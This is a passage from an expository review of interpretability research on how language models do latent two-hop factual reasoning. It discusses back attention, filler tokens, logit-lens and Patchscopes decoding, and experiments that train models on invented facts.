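Earlier work supplied the missing bridge entity from outside the model. Sakarvadia and colleagues (2023) injected a representation of it directly into the computation, and Li and colleagues (2024) used knowledge editing. As Biran and colleagues point out, both methods require knowing the bridge entity beforehand. Editing can also disrupt the model's other abilities. A researcher who inserts "John Lennon" has done the first hop for the model. If the answer then becomes "Yoko Ono", the model can do the second hop once Lennon is in the right place, but its own first hop could have been late, weak or missing.

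### When the bridge entity wins

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025), the main follow-up to the "too late" explanation, puts more weight on competition between possible answers. It uses the questions of Biran and colleagues but words them in reverse order, as in "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is". The answer is Leopold, and the bridge entity is Mozart's mother, Maria.

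The order matters because the model processes "mother" before "spouse", so the hidden states at "mother" are exactly the same as in "Mozart's mother is". In that simpler sentence, the later layers at "mother" already favor "Maria". They therefore also favor "Maria" in the two-hop question, where it is wrong.

For 568 questions in which all three entities were people, Yu and colleagues compared three candidates in LLaMA 2 7B: the correct answer, the bridge entity, and the answer the model would get by skipping the first relation. In the Mozart example, the third candidate is Constanze, Mozart's own wife. The correct answer ranked highest in 52.3% of the questions, the bridge entity in 42.4%, and the third candidate in 5.3%. The 52.3% is not an ordinary accuracy score, because the ranking included only these three names. When the correct answer did not rank highest, the bridge entity did about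 nine times out of ten.

Yu and colleagues then traced which neurons contributed to the output, and in which layers. In LLaMA 2 7B, layers 7 to 20 mostly add general information about a person, such as the names of several relatives. Layers 20 to 31 combine this with the relation to select one of them. In the failures, the last token received information about Maria from the token "mother" at around layer 28, which left only a few layers to retrieve Maria's spouse. Those layers made "Leopold" more likely, but the same information made "Maria" even more likely.

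They also patched hidden states to measure how much those at the position of the first relation affected the outcome. That position accounted for 1.7% of the total effect in successes and 5.4% in failures in LLaMA 2 7B, and for 5% and 18% in Llama 3.1 8B. The position of "mother" thus had more influence when the model failed, which would be odd if the model failed only because it had not identified the mother.

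Yu and colleagues say that their results partly agree with those of Biran and colleagues. In both accounts, information about the bridge entity arrives when too few useful layers remain. But in Yu and colleagues' newer account, the last layers have some access to the second fact, and the model fails because the bridge entity is a stronger candidate than the answer. This would explain why models so often reply "Denmark" when the question asks for its capital. It would also explain why the correct answer was decodable in many of the failures that Biran and colleagues examined, and why a small disturbance might sometimes be enough to make the model give that answer.

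Their remedy, back attention, is a trained version of sending information backwards. The model first runs normally and saves its hidden states. A lower layer then attends to the saved states of higher layers, at any position up to its own:

$$B = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{(h_s W_Q)(h_t W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d'}}\right) h_t W_V W_O$$

Here hₛ stands for the hidden states at the lower layer and hₜ for those at the higher layers. The W matrices are new trainable weights, and d′ is the length of the vectors that the attention compares. The model adds B to the lower layer's input and reruns from that layer. Unlike back-patching, which copies a state within one position, back attention can also move information between positions. In the Mozart question, back attention learned to bring information from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" to layer 6 at the last token.

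Yu and colleagues added this mechanism to layer 6 of five models and trained only the new weights. The table shows accuracy on two-hop questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset.

| Model | Original | With back attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5% | 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8% | 40.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.9% | 34.6% |

These gains are large, but it is unclear how much of them comes from sending information backwards, because only the modified models were trained on the task. Training alone can teach a model what kind of answer to give, so a model that tends to answer "Maria" could learn to give the second person instead. Qwen2.5 14B, the largest of the five models, had the lowest original score, which suggests that something other than ability limited its performance. A fairer comparison would train the same number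 of new weights without giving them access to higher layers.

A small experiment on arithmetic comes closer to such a comparison. Yu and colleagues trained three transformers from scratch to add two or three numbers. The one-layer model reached 83.8% accuracy, the two-layer model 92.5%, and a one-layer model with back attention 93.8%. All three were trained on the same task, so training on the task can't explain the difference. The model with back attention had more weights than the plain one-layer model, but only 57% as many as the two-layer one. In this experiment, using one layer a second time worked about as well as adding a second layer. Adding three numbers requires an intermediate result, but it doesn't involve stored facts about people or songs.

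### Filler tokens add width, not depth

Filler tokens, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on two-hop questions by 14 percentage points, test the explanation from another direction. They give the model more computation without sending any information back to an earlier layer. To see why, consider what a layer can use. In an ordinary transformer, the hidden state at position i after layer ℓ depends only on what the previous layer produced at that position and the ones before it:

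$$h_i^{\ell} = F_\ell\left(h_1^{\ell-1}, h_2^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_i^{\ell-1}\right)$$

Every step from the question to the answer therefore goes up by one layer, even when it also moves to another position, so a model with 32 layers can chain at most 32 steps. Adding 300 filler tokens gives the model 300 more positions to compute at, but it doesn't raise this limit, because each position has the same 32 layers.

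Suppose the model first represents John Lennon at layer 20, but only layer 10 stores the fact that he married Yoko Ono. A filler token after the question can then pick up "Lennon" only from layer 21 onwards, because layer 10 at the filler position uses the output of layer 9, where Lennon is not yet represented at any position. Adding more filler tokens doesn't change this. Repeating the question has the same limitation, since information from the late layers of the first copy can't reach the early layers of the second. Writing out "John Lennon" avoids the problem because the name then enters the model as input and is available at layer 10.

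If filler helps a model answer a question correctly, the model must already have had enough layers to do so. So the strict version of the "too late" explanation, in which the bridge entity cannot form before the last layer that stores the second fact, can't be true of that question.

A weaker version could still be true. At the end of the question, the same hidden state has to represent the last word, collect the relations and look up the first fact within a few layers. Filler positions have no meaning of their own to process, so "Lennon" might form at one of them at layer 9, even if it doesn't form at the question's own tokens until layer 20. Filler would then let the bridge entity form early enough for the second lookup by making better use of the same number of layers.

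Filler could also help for reasons unrelated to lateness. Several positions could look up the same fact and reinforce one another, or a weak trace of the answer could build up until it becomes stronger than the bridge entity. We can't tell from the scores which of these explanations is right. The scores also come from models whose developers have not published the full design, and the argument fails for a model that runs its layers more than once. For an open model with a known number of layers, one could compare the layer where the bridge entity first forms with and without filler. If the layer is the same and the answers still improve, lateness was not the problem in those questions.

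In some of the failures that filler doesn't repair, the second fact may be out of reach by the time the bridge entity forms. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a related problem in small models trained from scratch. The upper layers had learned to output facts that the lower layers had retrieved, but not to retrieve those facts themselves.

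## Correct answers without a visible intermediate step

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without any sign that it identified the bridge entity. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that when Llama 3 3B translates a word's opposite into Spanish, the opposite usually appears in its hidden states before the translation does. When it gives the year in which a film's director was born, the director hardly ever appears there, though the year does.

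The second kind of answer may come from a shortcut, like the direct path from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Or the model may represent the director in a form that the logit lens can't detect.

### Films and opposites

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked up where the logit lens ranks the bridge entity's first token at every layer and at every position from the input to the start of the answer. They then took the reciprocal of the best rank:

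$$s = \max_{\ell,\,i} \frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_{\ell,i}(e_2)}$$

Here ℓ is the layer and i is the position. A bridge entity scores 1 if it ranks first at any layer and position, 0.5 if its best rank is second, and 0.01 if its best rank is hundredth. In tasks that allow two routes, either intermediate step counts.

They scored only questions for which the model answered every hop and the full question correctly, and kept only the 12 of their 18 tasks that had at least ten such questions. They had to leave out the task closest to the running example, which goes from a song to its performer's year of birth.

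In Llama 3 3B, 82% of the questions scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Four other models showed a similar split, with 77% to 85% of questions in these two ranges. In Llama 3 3B, nearly all the questions about opposites scored at least 0.5, while nearly all those about films scored below 0.1. Even adding 100 instead of 10 before doubling could change whether the intermediate number was visible.

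The split looks sharp partly because of the measure. A score of at least 0.5 means first or second place, and a score below 0.1 means eleventh place or lower, so only ranks 3 to 10 lie in between. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a bridge entity in eleventh place ranks far higher than expected by chance, but it counts as very low, just like one in fifty-thousandth place. The low group may therefore include many weak traces. Conversely, taking the best rank from all layers and positions gives every bridge entity many chances to score high by accident.

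A visible bridge entity is a weak predictor of whether the model will be right. Across the 12 tasks, the average score accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.22). With so few tasks, a relationship this weak could easily be due to chance. In the other four models, r² ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

The bridge entity is also often visible when models answer incorrectly. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that, averaged over all tasks, it was less visible when the model answered incorrectly. They think this is mostly because some tasks contribute more failures than others, since the bridge entity was often clearly visible in the failures on individual tasks. Biran and colleagues likewise decoded it in many of the LLaMA models' failures.

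The prompts may favor the direct route because, unlike those in most other studies, they never name the relations. A list of film titles and years, for example, doesn't mention directors. Such prompts are reasonable for testing what a model does by default, but the model might well represent the director if asked for the director's year of birth. Khandelwal and Pavlick did use prompts with instructions, but only to measure accuracy.

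They also tested whether the intermediate step affects the answer, using pairs of tasks that share the first hop. Suppose the model is translating the opposite of "big" into Spanish, and a researcher inserts a hidden state from a run in which it translates the opposite of "hot" into German. If that state represents "cold", the model should become more likely to answer "frío", which neither run would produce on its own. Support for such answers rose by 0.20 on their scale, while support for the original answer fell by 0.95.

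The effects were smaller for questions about the headquarters or chief executive of a product's maker. On these questions, the patch had more effect when a bridge entity was visible than when it wasn't. This suggests that the model processes the two groups differently, but it isn't conclusive, because the inserted state may carry "hot" and not "cold". The state was also inserted where visible bridge entities typically peak, so the test could have missed a bridge entity that the model uses at another layer or position.

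### Adding the same vector to every film

Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that the model skips the bridge entity when a task has a simple geometric form. A token enters the first layer as a vector called its embedding. At the end, the model scores each possible output token by comparing the hidden state with another vector, the token's unembedding. In some tasks, a translation, which adds the same vector t to any input's embedding, might lead close to the unembedding of the right answer.

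They fitted t for each task on 100 examples. With x for the average embedding of the input's tokens and y for the unembedding of the answer's first token, the least-squares solution is

$$t = \arg\min_t \sum_{i=1}^{100} \lVert x_i + t - y_i \rVert^2 = \bar y - \bar x$$

where the bars denote averages. They then measured how closely x + t pointed in the direction of y on the remaining examples. The better the translation fitted a task, the less visible the bridge entity was, with an r² of 0.65 in Llama 3 3B and an average of 0.66 across the five models.

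When they repeated the analysis with a version of Patchscopes, r² fell to 0.30. They suggest that the logit lens may suit these intermediate steps better. They interpret the geometry to mean that a model treats some functions as basic units, because training has given those functions a good representation, and composes facts for the rest. Going from a film to a year would then be a single step for the model.

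A good fit doesn't necessarily mean that the model links each film to its own year, however. The solution for t depends only on the averages, so it would be the same if someone shuffled the years among the films. Substituting it gives

$$x + t = \bar y + (x - \bar x)$$

which is the average answer plus whatever distinguishes this film from the average film. If all the answers have similar unembeddings, the average answer is already close to each of them, and the translation fits well even for the wrong film. Years of birth are probably such a case, because most well-known directors were born within a few decades of each other.

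Another of their results fits this explanation. The visibility of the bridge entity also correlated fairly strongly with how well a translation fits the second hop alone (r² = 0.51), but hardly at all with how well it fits the first hop (r² = 0.02). The second hop has the same answers as the full question, so the correlation may depend on how similar the answers are to each other. One could check this by comparing how well each film fits its own year with how well it fits another film's year.

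A further complication is that Llama 3 splits "1942" into the tokens "194" and "2", so the first token gives only the decade. A model could estimate the decade from the film and identify Martin Scorsese only when it has to produce the "2". Khandelwal and Pavlick examined only the positions before the first token of the answer, so they would have missed this. The model did give the exact year in all the questions they scored.

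### Answers that surface before the first bridge entity

With longer chains, the order of the steps can also be surprising. For example, "the capital of the country where the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* was born" takes four hops, from *Imagine* to Lennon, Ono, Japan and Tokyo. If the model worked through the chain in order, Lennon should become decodable first and Tokyo last.

Liu and colleagues tested this with Patchscopes on two- to four-hop questions from the MQuAKE benchmark, using Llama 3 8B and the older GPT-J 6B. They looked for the first bridge entity at the last token of the entity named in the question, and for the final answer at the last token of the whole question. The table shows the average first layer at which each became decodable when Llama 3 8B answered correctly. The filtered columns use only the 10% of each question's Patchscopes outputs that were most similar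 to the question. The last column covers only questions for which both entities were decodable.

| Hops | First bridge | Answer | First bridge, filtered | Answer, filtered | Questions with the answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 5.4 | 11.5 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 7.4 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 70% |

Layer-order inversion means that the answer appears at an earlier layer than the bridge entity. In one model, the answer appears on average more than five layers after the bridge entity for two-hop questions and slightly after it for three-hop questions. It appears earlier only for four-hop questions. In GPT-J, the answer's average layer is later than the first bridge entity's for every number of hops. The evidence against strictly sequential processing therefore comes mainly from four-hop questions in one model.

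Liu and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call recall and extraction. In early layers, the MLPs recall many facts related to the text so far, each with some probability. Later words add context, so "capital", "country" and "*Imagine*" together may bring up Tokyo before the model has identified Lennon. In later layers, attention extracts whichever recalled information best answers the question. For a two-hop question x, their formula for the probability of the answer is roughly

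$$P(e_3 \mid x) \approx P(\text{hops} \mid x)\,P(e_2 \mid e_1, r_1)\,P(e_3 \mid e_2, r_2) + P(\text{direct} \mid x)\,P(e_3 \mid \text{direct}, x)$$

plus terms for any other routes. The first term goes through the bridge entity and the second recalls the answer directly. The formula allows any mixture of the two, so by itself it doesn't predict when the answer should appear first.

To test whether early recall matters, the researchers ran each question again with random noise added to the named entity's embedding. They then inserted single activations from this noisy run into a normal run and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer activations at the last few tokens lowered this probability more than replacing activations at the named entity, especially in longer chains. The researchers compare this early recall to intuition. In Llama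 3 8B, replacing activations at the last few tokens had much less effect than replacing them at the named entity.

This fits poorly with their account. In Llama 3 8B, the answer appears before the first bridge entity on average, but the model's answers depend little on the early layers at the end of the question. GPT-J depends on those layers more, but its answer does not appear before the bridge entity on average. The noise also damages everything the activation contains about the named entity. The drop in GPT-J shows that the model uses some of this information, but it could be using just the name *Imagine*, copied to the end of the question for a later lookup.

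When the models got a question wrong despite knowing every fact, the later entities were harder to decode in early layers, and the right answer often did not stand out from the bridge entities in later layers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models recalled or extracted too little. But a model about to give a wrong answer would probably show a weaker trace of the right one, whatever caused the failure.

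### How much could be decoding noise

Some of the early answers are probably accidental. At the last token of the named entity, the answer to three-hop questions first appeared at layer 2.6 on average, before the first bridge entity, but at layer 6.8 with the filter. For four-hop questions, the filter reduced the inversion from 1.4 layers to 0.8, and a version of the filter that ranks all outputs in the dataset together reduced it to 0.2.

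It doesn't take many accidents to produce an early average. Liu and colleagues used the same procedure as Biran and colleagues, which gives 96 continuations for each hidden state in a model with 32 layers. If each continuation had a 0.2% chance of naming the answer by accident, the chance of at least one hit per layer would be

$$1 - 0.998^{96} \approx 17\%$$

and the first hit would come around the sixth layer on average. Accidents can't be this common for every question, because then nearly every answer would be decodable in some layer. Both entities were in fact decodable in only 116 of the 275 correctly answered four-hop questions. But accidents are probably more common when the answer is a country, and filtering by similarity may not help there, since a description of some country does resemble a question about a country.

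A better control would count how often the answer to one question appears in the model's hidden states when it processes a different question. If "Tokyo" appears at layer 4 as often when the right answer is "Paris" as when it is "Tokyo", the early hits are not evidence that the model has found the answer by that layer.

### Several candidates at once

A model might also use several possible bridge entities in parallel, which Shalev and colleagues call distributional reasoning. Their example is a question about the first letter of a banana's color. In the middle layers of Llama 2 13B, "yellow", "brown" and "green" all become more active, followed by the letters y, b and g in the later layers.

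They tested the idea on 6,547 questions about celebrities' countries of birth, using four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. For each question, they recorded the logit-lens scores of 117 countries in a middle layer. They then used a linear model to predict the final scores of all the possible answers:

$$\hat a_{\text{answers}} = Q\,a_{\text{countries}}$$

Q depends on the second hop, such as from a country to its calling code, but is the same for every celebrity. From about two thirds of the way through the network, the countries' scores explained, on average, more than half of the variation in the answers' scores. For the first digit of calling codes in Llama 2 13B, they explained 86%. They were also better predictors than the answers' own scores in the middle layers.

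The method worked less well for 100 invented people, but it still explained over 30% of the variation on average, and 61% for calling codes. The models can't have memorized calling codes for invented people, so a stored association between person and answer can't explain this result. Instead, an Italian-sounding name may make Italy the strongest candidate for country of birth and Switzerland a weaker one, and the model could then activate each country's calling code in proportion to the strength of that candidate.

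However, the name could activate the countries and the answers separately. If it activates Italy more than Switzerland, it may activate Rome more than Bern for the same reason, without the model using the countries to find the capitals. Shalev and colleagues argue this is less plausible when a whole series of candidates ranks in the same order as their answers, but they acknowledge they did not test causation. Their method also doesn't cover bridge entities such as years, which have no single clear token.

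A model could answer correctly while the right bridge entity ranks low if it represents several candidates in parallel. Suppose it represents a dozen possible directors for a film, most of them born in the 1940s. Each representation may be too weak to rank near the top, but together they could still make "194" the most probable first token. Khandelwal and Pavlick's measure would then detect no director, even though the model's answer depended on directors. But to get the last digit right, the model would eventually have to favor one of them.

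### Bridge entities that the tools miss

The logit lens misses information that a layer stores in a different form from the output. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites findings that the lens fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. In *Senses Wide Shut* (2026), the lens showed almost no trace of the correct answer at any layer of three models that process several kinds of input, such as text and sound. Trained classifiers could still detect misleading inputs from the models' hidden states with 83% to 99% accuracy.

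Anthropic's Jacobian lens corrects for differences between layers, but it can also miss information that a model is using. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers had Claude continue passages whose lines were all about the same length. Claude broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked Claude for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping those numbers changed Claude's answer but not where it broke the lines.

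The same intermediate result can be easier to decode in one prompt than in another. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 to add two numbers it had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. When the answer directly followed the question, the sum was clearly decodable in correct runs, but the two recalled numbers were only weakly decodable. With ten dots between the question and the answer, the first number was decodable at the early dots and the second at later ones. The model presumably retrieved both numbers without the dots too, since it could not otherwise have given the right sum so often.

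They also improved the readings without training a classifier. Some tokens rank high in the logit lens for every question because of the format, so the researchers subtracted the average over many questions, combined the scores across positions, and gave the top 50 tokens to another language model to interpret. With filler, this recovered the hidden values in 82% to 94% of cases. One task was a real two-hop question asking for the last letter of an Indian state capital's name. The raw logit lens can therefore make a bridge entity look weaker than it is, because tokens unrelated to the question may rank above it.

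Trained classifiers can also miss the bridge entity. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, trained classifiers on single-hop questions to predict the answer from the hidden state at the last token of the named entity. They used these classifiers to look for the bridge entity in two-hop questions that three models answered with a chain of thought. In 32% to 54% of the questions, depending on the model, the chain of thought named a bridge entity that the classifier had not found.

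Hong and colleagues suggest that the models took a shortcut to the answer in these cases. But they also ran the classifier on the first written step, just before the model wrote the bridge entity's name. If a model writes "The spouse of Hailey Bieber is Justin Bieber", it must represent Justin Bieber by the time it writes his name. If the classifier doesn't detect him at "Hailey Bieber", either it missed a representation that was there or the model had not formed one yet. In some cases the model also wrote the wrong name, so the figures combine several kinds of mismatch.

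Some evidence suggests that interpretability tools do not miss much. The Anthropic researchers also built representations of bridge entities without the Jacobian lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that implied the same entity in different ways. The lens could read only 10% to 15% of the variation in these representations. Yet swapping the readable part changed the answer to match the new entity in 61% of 90 two-hop questions, while swapping the rest did so in 28%. When the researchers kept the readable part fixed, swapping the rest changed the answer in only 6%.

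For ordinary entities such as countries, the part of a bridge entity's representation that a model uses therefore seems mostly readable with a good lens. This may be less true of numbers. In another experiment from the same study, swapping number words changed the answer much less reliably than swapping countries did. The model may compute with small numbers in a form that doesn't correspond to any word.

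### Telling the explanations apart

The films are the hardest case to interpret because a stored association, a group of candidate directors and an unreadable representation of the right director would all look much the same through the logit lens. An intervention that doesn't depend on readable words could distinguish them. Researchers could average a model's hidden states over many Scorsese films, subtract the average over films by other directors, and treat the result as the model's representation of Scorsese. They could then replace it with the equivalent for Christopher Nolan, who was born in 1970, while the model processes Scorsese's *Cape Fear*.

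If the answer changes from 1942 to 1970, the model was using the director in a form that the lens did not detect. The two representations might also encode when the films were made, so the experiment would need pairs of directors who worked at the same time but were born in different decades. If the model weighs several directors at once, replacing one should shift the answer only partly, and replacing more should shift it further.

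If the model stores a direct association between film and year, the swap should not change the answer at any layer. A badly constructed representation of Nolan would also leave the answer unchanged, so the same swap must be shown to work on a question that asks explicitly for the director's year of birth. Another test is to remove the first fact from the model. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models still answered some multi-hop questions correctly after researchers had removed the first-hop fact. If a model still answers "1942" after the fact of who directed *Cape Fear* has been completely removed, it probably has a direct association.

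Answers that appear early need a different test, because the model may not rely on them. Zhang and colleagues ran a suitable control on small models trained from scratch. They replaced the hidden state of the bridge entity with one for the same entity from another fact, and the hidden state at the second relation with one from a question that had a different answer. This removed any early trace of the right answer, so a model that still answered correctly must have found it from the bridge entity. A similar experiment in Llama 3 8B could remove the early trace of "Tokyo" from the end of the question and leave "Lennon" in place. If the model still answers "Tokyo", it didn't need the early trace.

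## When models trained on invented facts learn to combine them

Nobody can list every text about John Lennon or Martin Scorsese in a large model's training data, so a correct answer about them could always be memorized. Researchers can remove this doubt by training a model on invented facts. Suppose that Russ, Russ's spouse Hay and Hay's birthplace, Showing, exist only in sentences that a researcher has written, and that none of these sentences mentions both Russ and Showing. The model then can't have memorized a direct link between the two, so it has to combine two facts to say where Russ's spouse was born. The researcher also controls how often each fact appears in training and in what kind of sentence, and the kind of sentence makes a large difference.

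### One invented fact or two

Russ, Hay and Showing come from Balesni and colleagues, who generated 693 such triplets and paraphrased every question about them 30 times. They then fine-tuned (trained a little further) four finished models on this data: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. For 450 triplets, the data also included the two-hop question and its answer, with and without a chain of thought, to teach the models the procedure. For the other 243, the data contained only the single facts, and the researchers tested whether the models could answer the two-hop questions.

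The models could mostly combine the facts with a chain of thought, but all four scored at chance without one. A model can score at chance and still slightly prefer the right city, so Balesni and colleagues also checked how much probability the two open models gave to the correct answers. It was about the same as for answers shuffled at random among the questions.

When Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) first published this result in *The Two-Hop Curse*, they concluded that language models lack a general capability for latent two-hop reasoning. They compared the failure to the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A is B" doesn't learn "B is A". They also tested nine models on real facts. One of them, Llama 3.1 405B, got every question wrong in about half of the categories. The researchers suspected that its successes in the other categories came from facts that had appeared together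 in training.

Their own data gave some support to that suspicion. Llama 3 8B answered some of the two-hop questions when each training document stated both facts about Russ and Hay. But this is weak evidence that the model combined the facts, because a document that mentions Russ and then Showing also lets it link Russ to Showing directly.

The current version of the study reaches a very different conclusion because it adds an experiment that pairs an invented fact with a real one. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favorite language. The model had to supply the second fact, that Martin Odersky created Scala, from its original training. The experiment used 17 small datasets of about 20 invented facts each.

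Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If it could recall the real fact for every two-hop question it got right, it correctly answered about 0.20 / 0.65 = 31% of the questions for which it could recall both facts. The compositionality gap would then be about 69%.

Some examples rule out shortcuts better than others. In another example, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model could get from her name to Helsinki without using the invented fact. But nothing in her name suggests Scala. Balesni and colleagues now call language models "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning, which seems right if it means that they can sometimes do it. However, a 20% success rate is not evidence of reliability, and the experiment covered only one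 model.

It is still unclear why a model can combine an invented fact with one from its original training, but not with another invented fact. Balesni and colleagues considered whether fine-tuning stores facts differently from the original training, but they point out that this alone doesn't explain why a model can combine one fact of each kind. Models trained from scratch are easier to interpret because the researcher controls how both facts appear in training.

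### Combining facts after very long training

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained 8-layer transformers only on invented facts. Their main dataset had 2,000 entities, each linked to others by 20 random facts, for a total of 40,000. The training data included 5% of these facts only as single facts, and the other 95% both as single facts and as parts of two-hop facts, such as "Russ's spouse's birthplace is Showing". It contained 7.2 two-hop facts for each fact in the larger group.

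After about 14,000 training steps, the model got over 99% of the training data right but answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions built from the larger group of facts, which suggests it had mostly memorized the data. Wang and colleagues kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on the new questions rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. But accuracy stayed at zero on questions built from two set-aside facts, even after 2 million steps.

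In its first five layers, the trained model looked up the first fact and formed the bridge entity at the position of the first relation ("spouse"). Above layer 5, it combined the bridge entity with the second relation and looked up the answer. The logit lens could already read the bridge entity when the long training began, but replacing the hidden state that contained it rarely changed the answer. That state's influence on the answer grew only as the model learned to handle new combinations. So for a long time this model represented the bridge entity without using it, as researchers suspect large models sometimes do.

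Why would a model that already fits its training data change its method? Wang and colleagues explain it by counting how many facts each method has to store. Let N be the number of single facts in the larger group and φ the number of two-hop facts per single fact. Memorizing everything requires storing all the single facts and all the two-hop ones. Combining requires the single facts in the lower layers and, in the upper layers, a second copy of those that serve as second hops:

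$$N_{\text{memorize}} = N + \varphi N, \qquad N_{\text{combine}} \le 2N$$

With N = 38,000 and φ = 7.2, memorizing every two-hop fact along with the single facts means storing 311,600 facts, while combining single facts means storing at most 76,000. Training included a small penalty on large weights, which in the long run favors the method that stores less. If this explanation is right, a higher φ should speed up the change from memorizing to combining, and it did. With 18 two-hop facts per single fact, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio did not have this effect.

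The same count explains why the model fails on set-aside facts. These facts never served as second hops during training, so the model would have gained nothing by storing a second copy in the upper layers.

Results on a task without a second hop support this account. Wang and colleagues trained another model to compare two entities, for example by age. The model can look up both ages in parallel in the lower layers and compare them in higher layers, so it needs only one copy of each age. This model did learn to compare entities whose ages it had seen only as single facts. Claude Opus 4.5 shows a similar contrast on real facts. It can usually add two recalled numbers but can rarely look up the element that corresponds to their sum.

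### Which fact has to appear in two-hop training

In the questions that Wang and colleagues' model failed, both facts came from the set-aside group, so either hop could have caused the failure. Zhang and colleagues built their data the same way and trained a similar 8-layer model for 3.5 million steps, but they tested all four combinations, with the fact for each hop coming from either the set-aside group or the rest.

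| First fact | Second fact | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Used in two-hop training | Used in two-hop training | about 100% |
| Seen only as a single fact | Used in two-hop training | over 80% |
| Used in two-hop training | Seen only as a single fact | almost 0% |
| Seen only as a single fact | Seen only as a single fact | almost 0% |

Whether the model can combine two facts depends mostly on whether it was trained to use the second one as a second hop. If it was trained to use "Hay was born in Showing" this way, it can usually work out where a person's spouse was born, even if it has seen that person's marriage to Hay only as a single fact. Without that training, it fails no matter which first fact leads to Hay.

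To find out why the second row works, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model represents an entity the same way whichever fact leads to it. For example, if Hay is both Russ's spouse and Ben's boss, the researchers took the layer 5 hidden state for Hay from "Ben's boss" and inserted it into the question about where Russ's spouse was born. If the model still answers "Showing", the two hidden states are interchangeable. As a control, they inserted random noise at the same place. This lowered accuracy, which confirmed that the model depends on this hidden state.

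Early in training, the swap usually failed. Each route to Hay produced a different version of it, and the model was still answering from memory. Later, swaps began to work for hidden states from facts used in two-hop training, just as accuracy on the first row of the table rose. Swaps with hidden states from set-aside facts began to work later still, when accuracy on the second row rose. The match in timing is good evidence that the model can answer new questions once its lower layers produce one common version of Hay.

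The last two rows need a different explanation, because the first hop works there. When a model learns "Hay was born in Showing" as a single fact, the word "Hay" is in the input, so the lower layers can find "Showing" by layer 5. The upper layers only have to turn a representation of Showing into the word. They never learn to look up Hay's birthplace, which the two-hop question requires.

Zhang and colleagues found that, for single facts, a fixed linear function could predict the final hidden state almost perfectly from the one at layer 5, which suggests that little remained to be looked up after that layer. The fit was clearly worse for two-hop questions. They also blocked attention in three layers at a time. For single facts, preventing the relation from attending to the entity greatly reduced accuracy in the lower layers but had hardly any effect in layers 6 to 8. For two-hop questions,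 preventing the second relation from attending to the bridge entity's position had almost no effect in the lower layers but brought accuracy close to zero in layers 6 to 8. The two kinds of question therefore depend on different parts of the network, even when they require the same fact.

In the most convincing test, Zhang and colleagues taught the upper layers the set-aside facts they lacked. They took the hidden states that normally represent an entity and a relation at layer 5, fed them directly into layer 6, and trained the upper layers to give the right answer for each fact. This training included no two-hop questions, but accuracy improved substantially on both of the failing rows. In a variant, they fed the facts into the upper half of the network in the form that normally enters the first layer, and accuracy on the third row rose from almost zero to nearly 100%.

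However, the variant lowered accuracy on the second row from over 80% to about 6%. Zhang and colleagues think training the upper layers on the same facts in two forms disturbed the common version of each entity. Running the same layers twice worked better, since the model then needs only one copy of each fact.

### People who appear only in single facts

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* found the same failure in a training study that used ordinary English. The researchers wrote short biographies of 100,000 invented people, giving each a birthday, a birthplace, a university, a friend, an enemy and other details. They divided the people into two groups of 50,000 so that each person's friend and enemy belonged to the same group as that person. One group appeared only in the biographies, while the other also appeared in sentences about two-hop facts, written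 in various formats.

Without such sentences, two-hop accuracy on the biography-only group was 1% for GPT-2 models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters, although single-hop accuracy could reach 97%.

The researchers tried nine formats. The table gives two-hop accuracy for the five they used individually. For the group with two-hop sentences, it covers only people whose two-hop questions were not in the fine-tuning data.

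| Format of the added text | People in two-hop sentences | People in biographies only |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts as structured data | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences that omit the bridge entity | 54% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the bridge entity | 2% | 2% |
| Structured data that omits the bridge entity | 71% | 1% |
| Structured data that names the bridge entity | 2% | 2% |

A sentence of the second kind is "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." One of the third kind is "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford." Mixtures of formats scored 68% to 76% for people in two-hop sentences, but at most 1% for other people.

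The successes in this table are weak evidence of two-hop reasoning. A sentence that omits the bridge entity states the answer to the two-hop question, so the model could memorize "Ashford" as a fact about Marcus without using Delia at all. The same model scored 1% on three-hop questions, whose answers no sentence stated. The researchers also suspect that the added text creates associations for particular people and doesn't teach a reusable way of combining facts. This would explain why the sentences didn't help when they named Delia. With her name just before "was born in", the model can predict "Ashford" from her alone, without connecting the city with Marcus.

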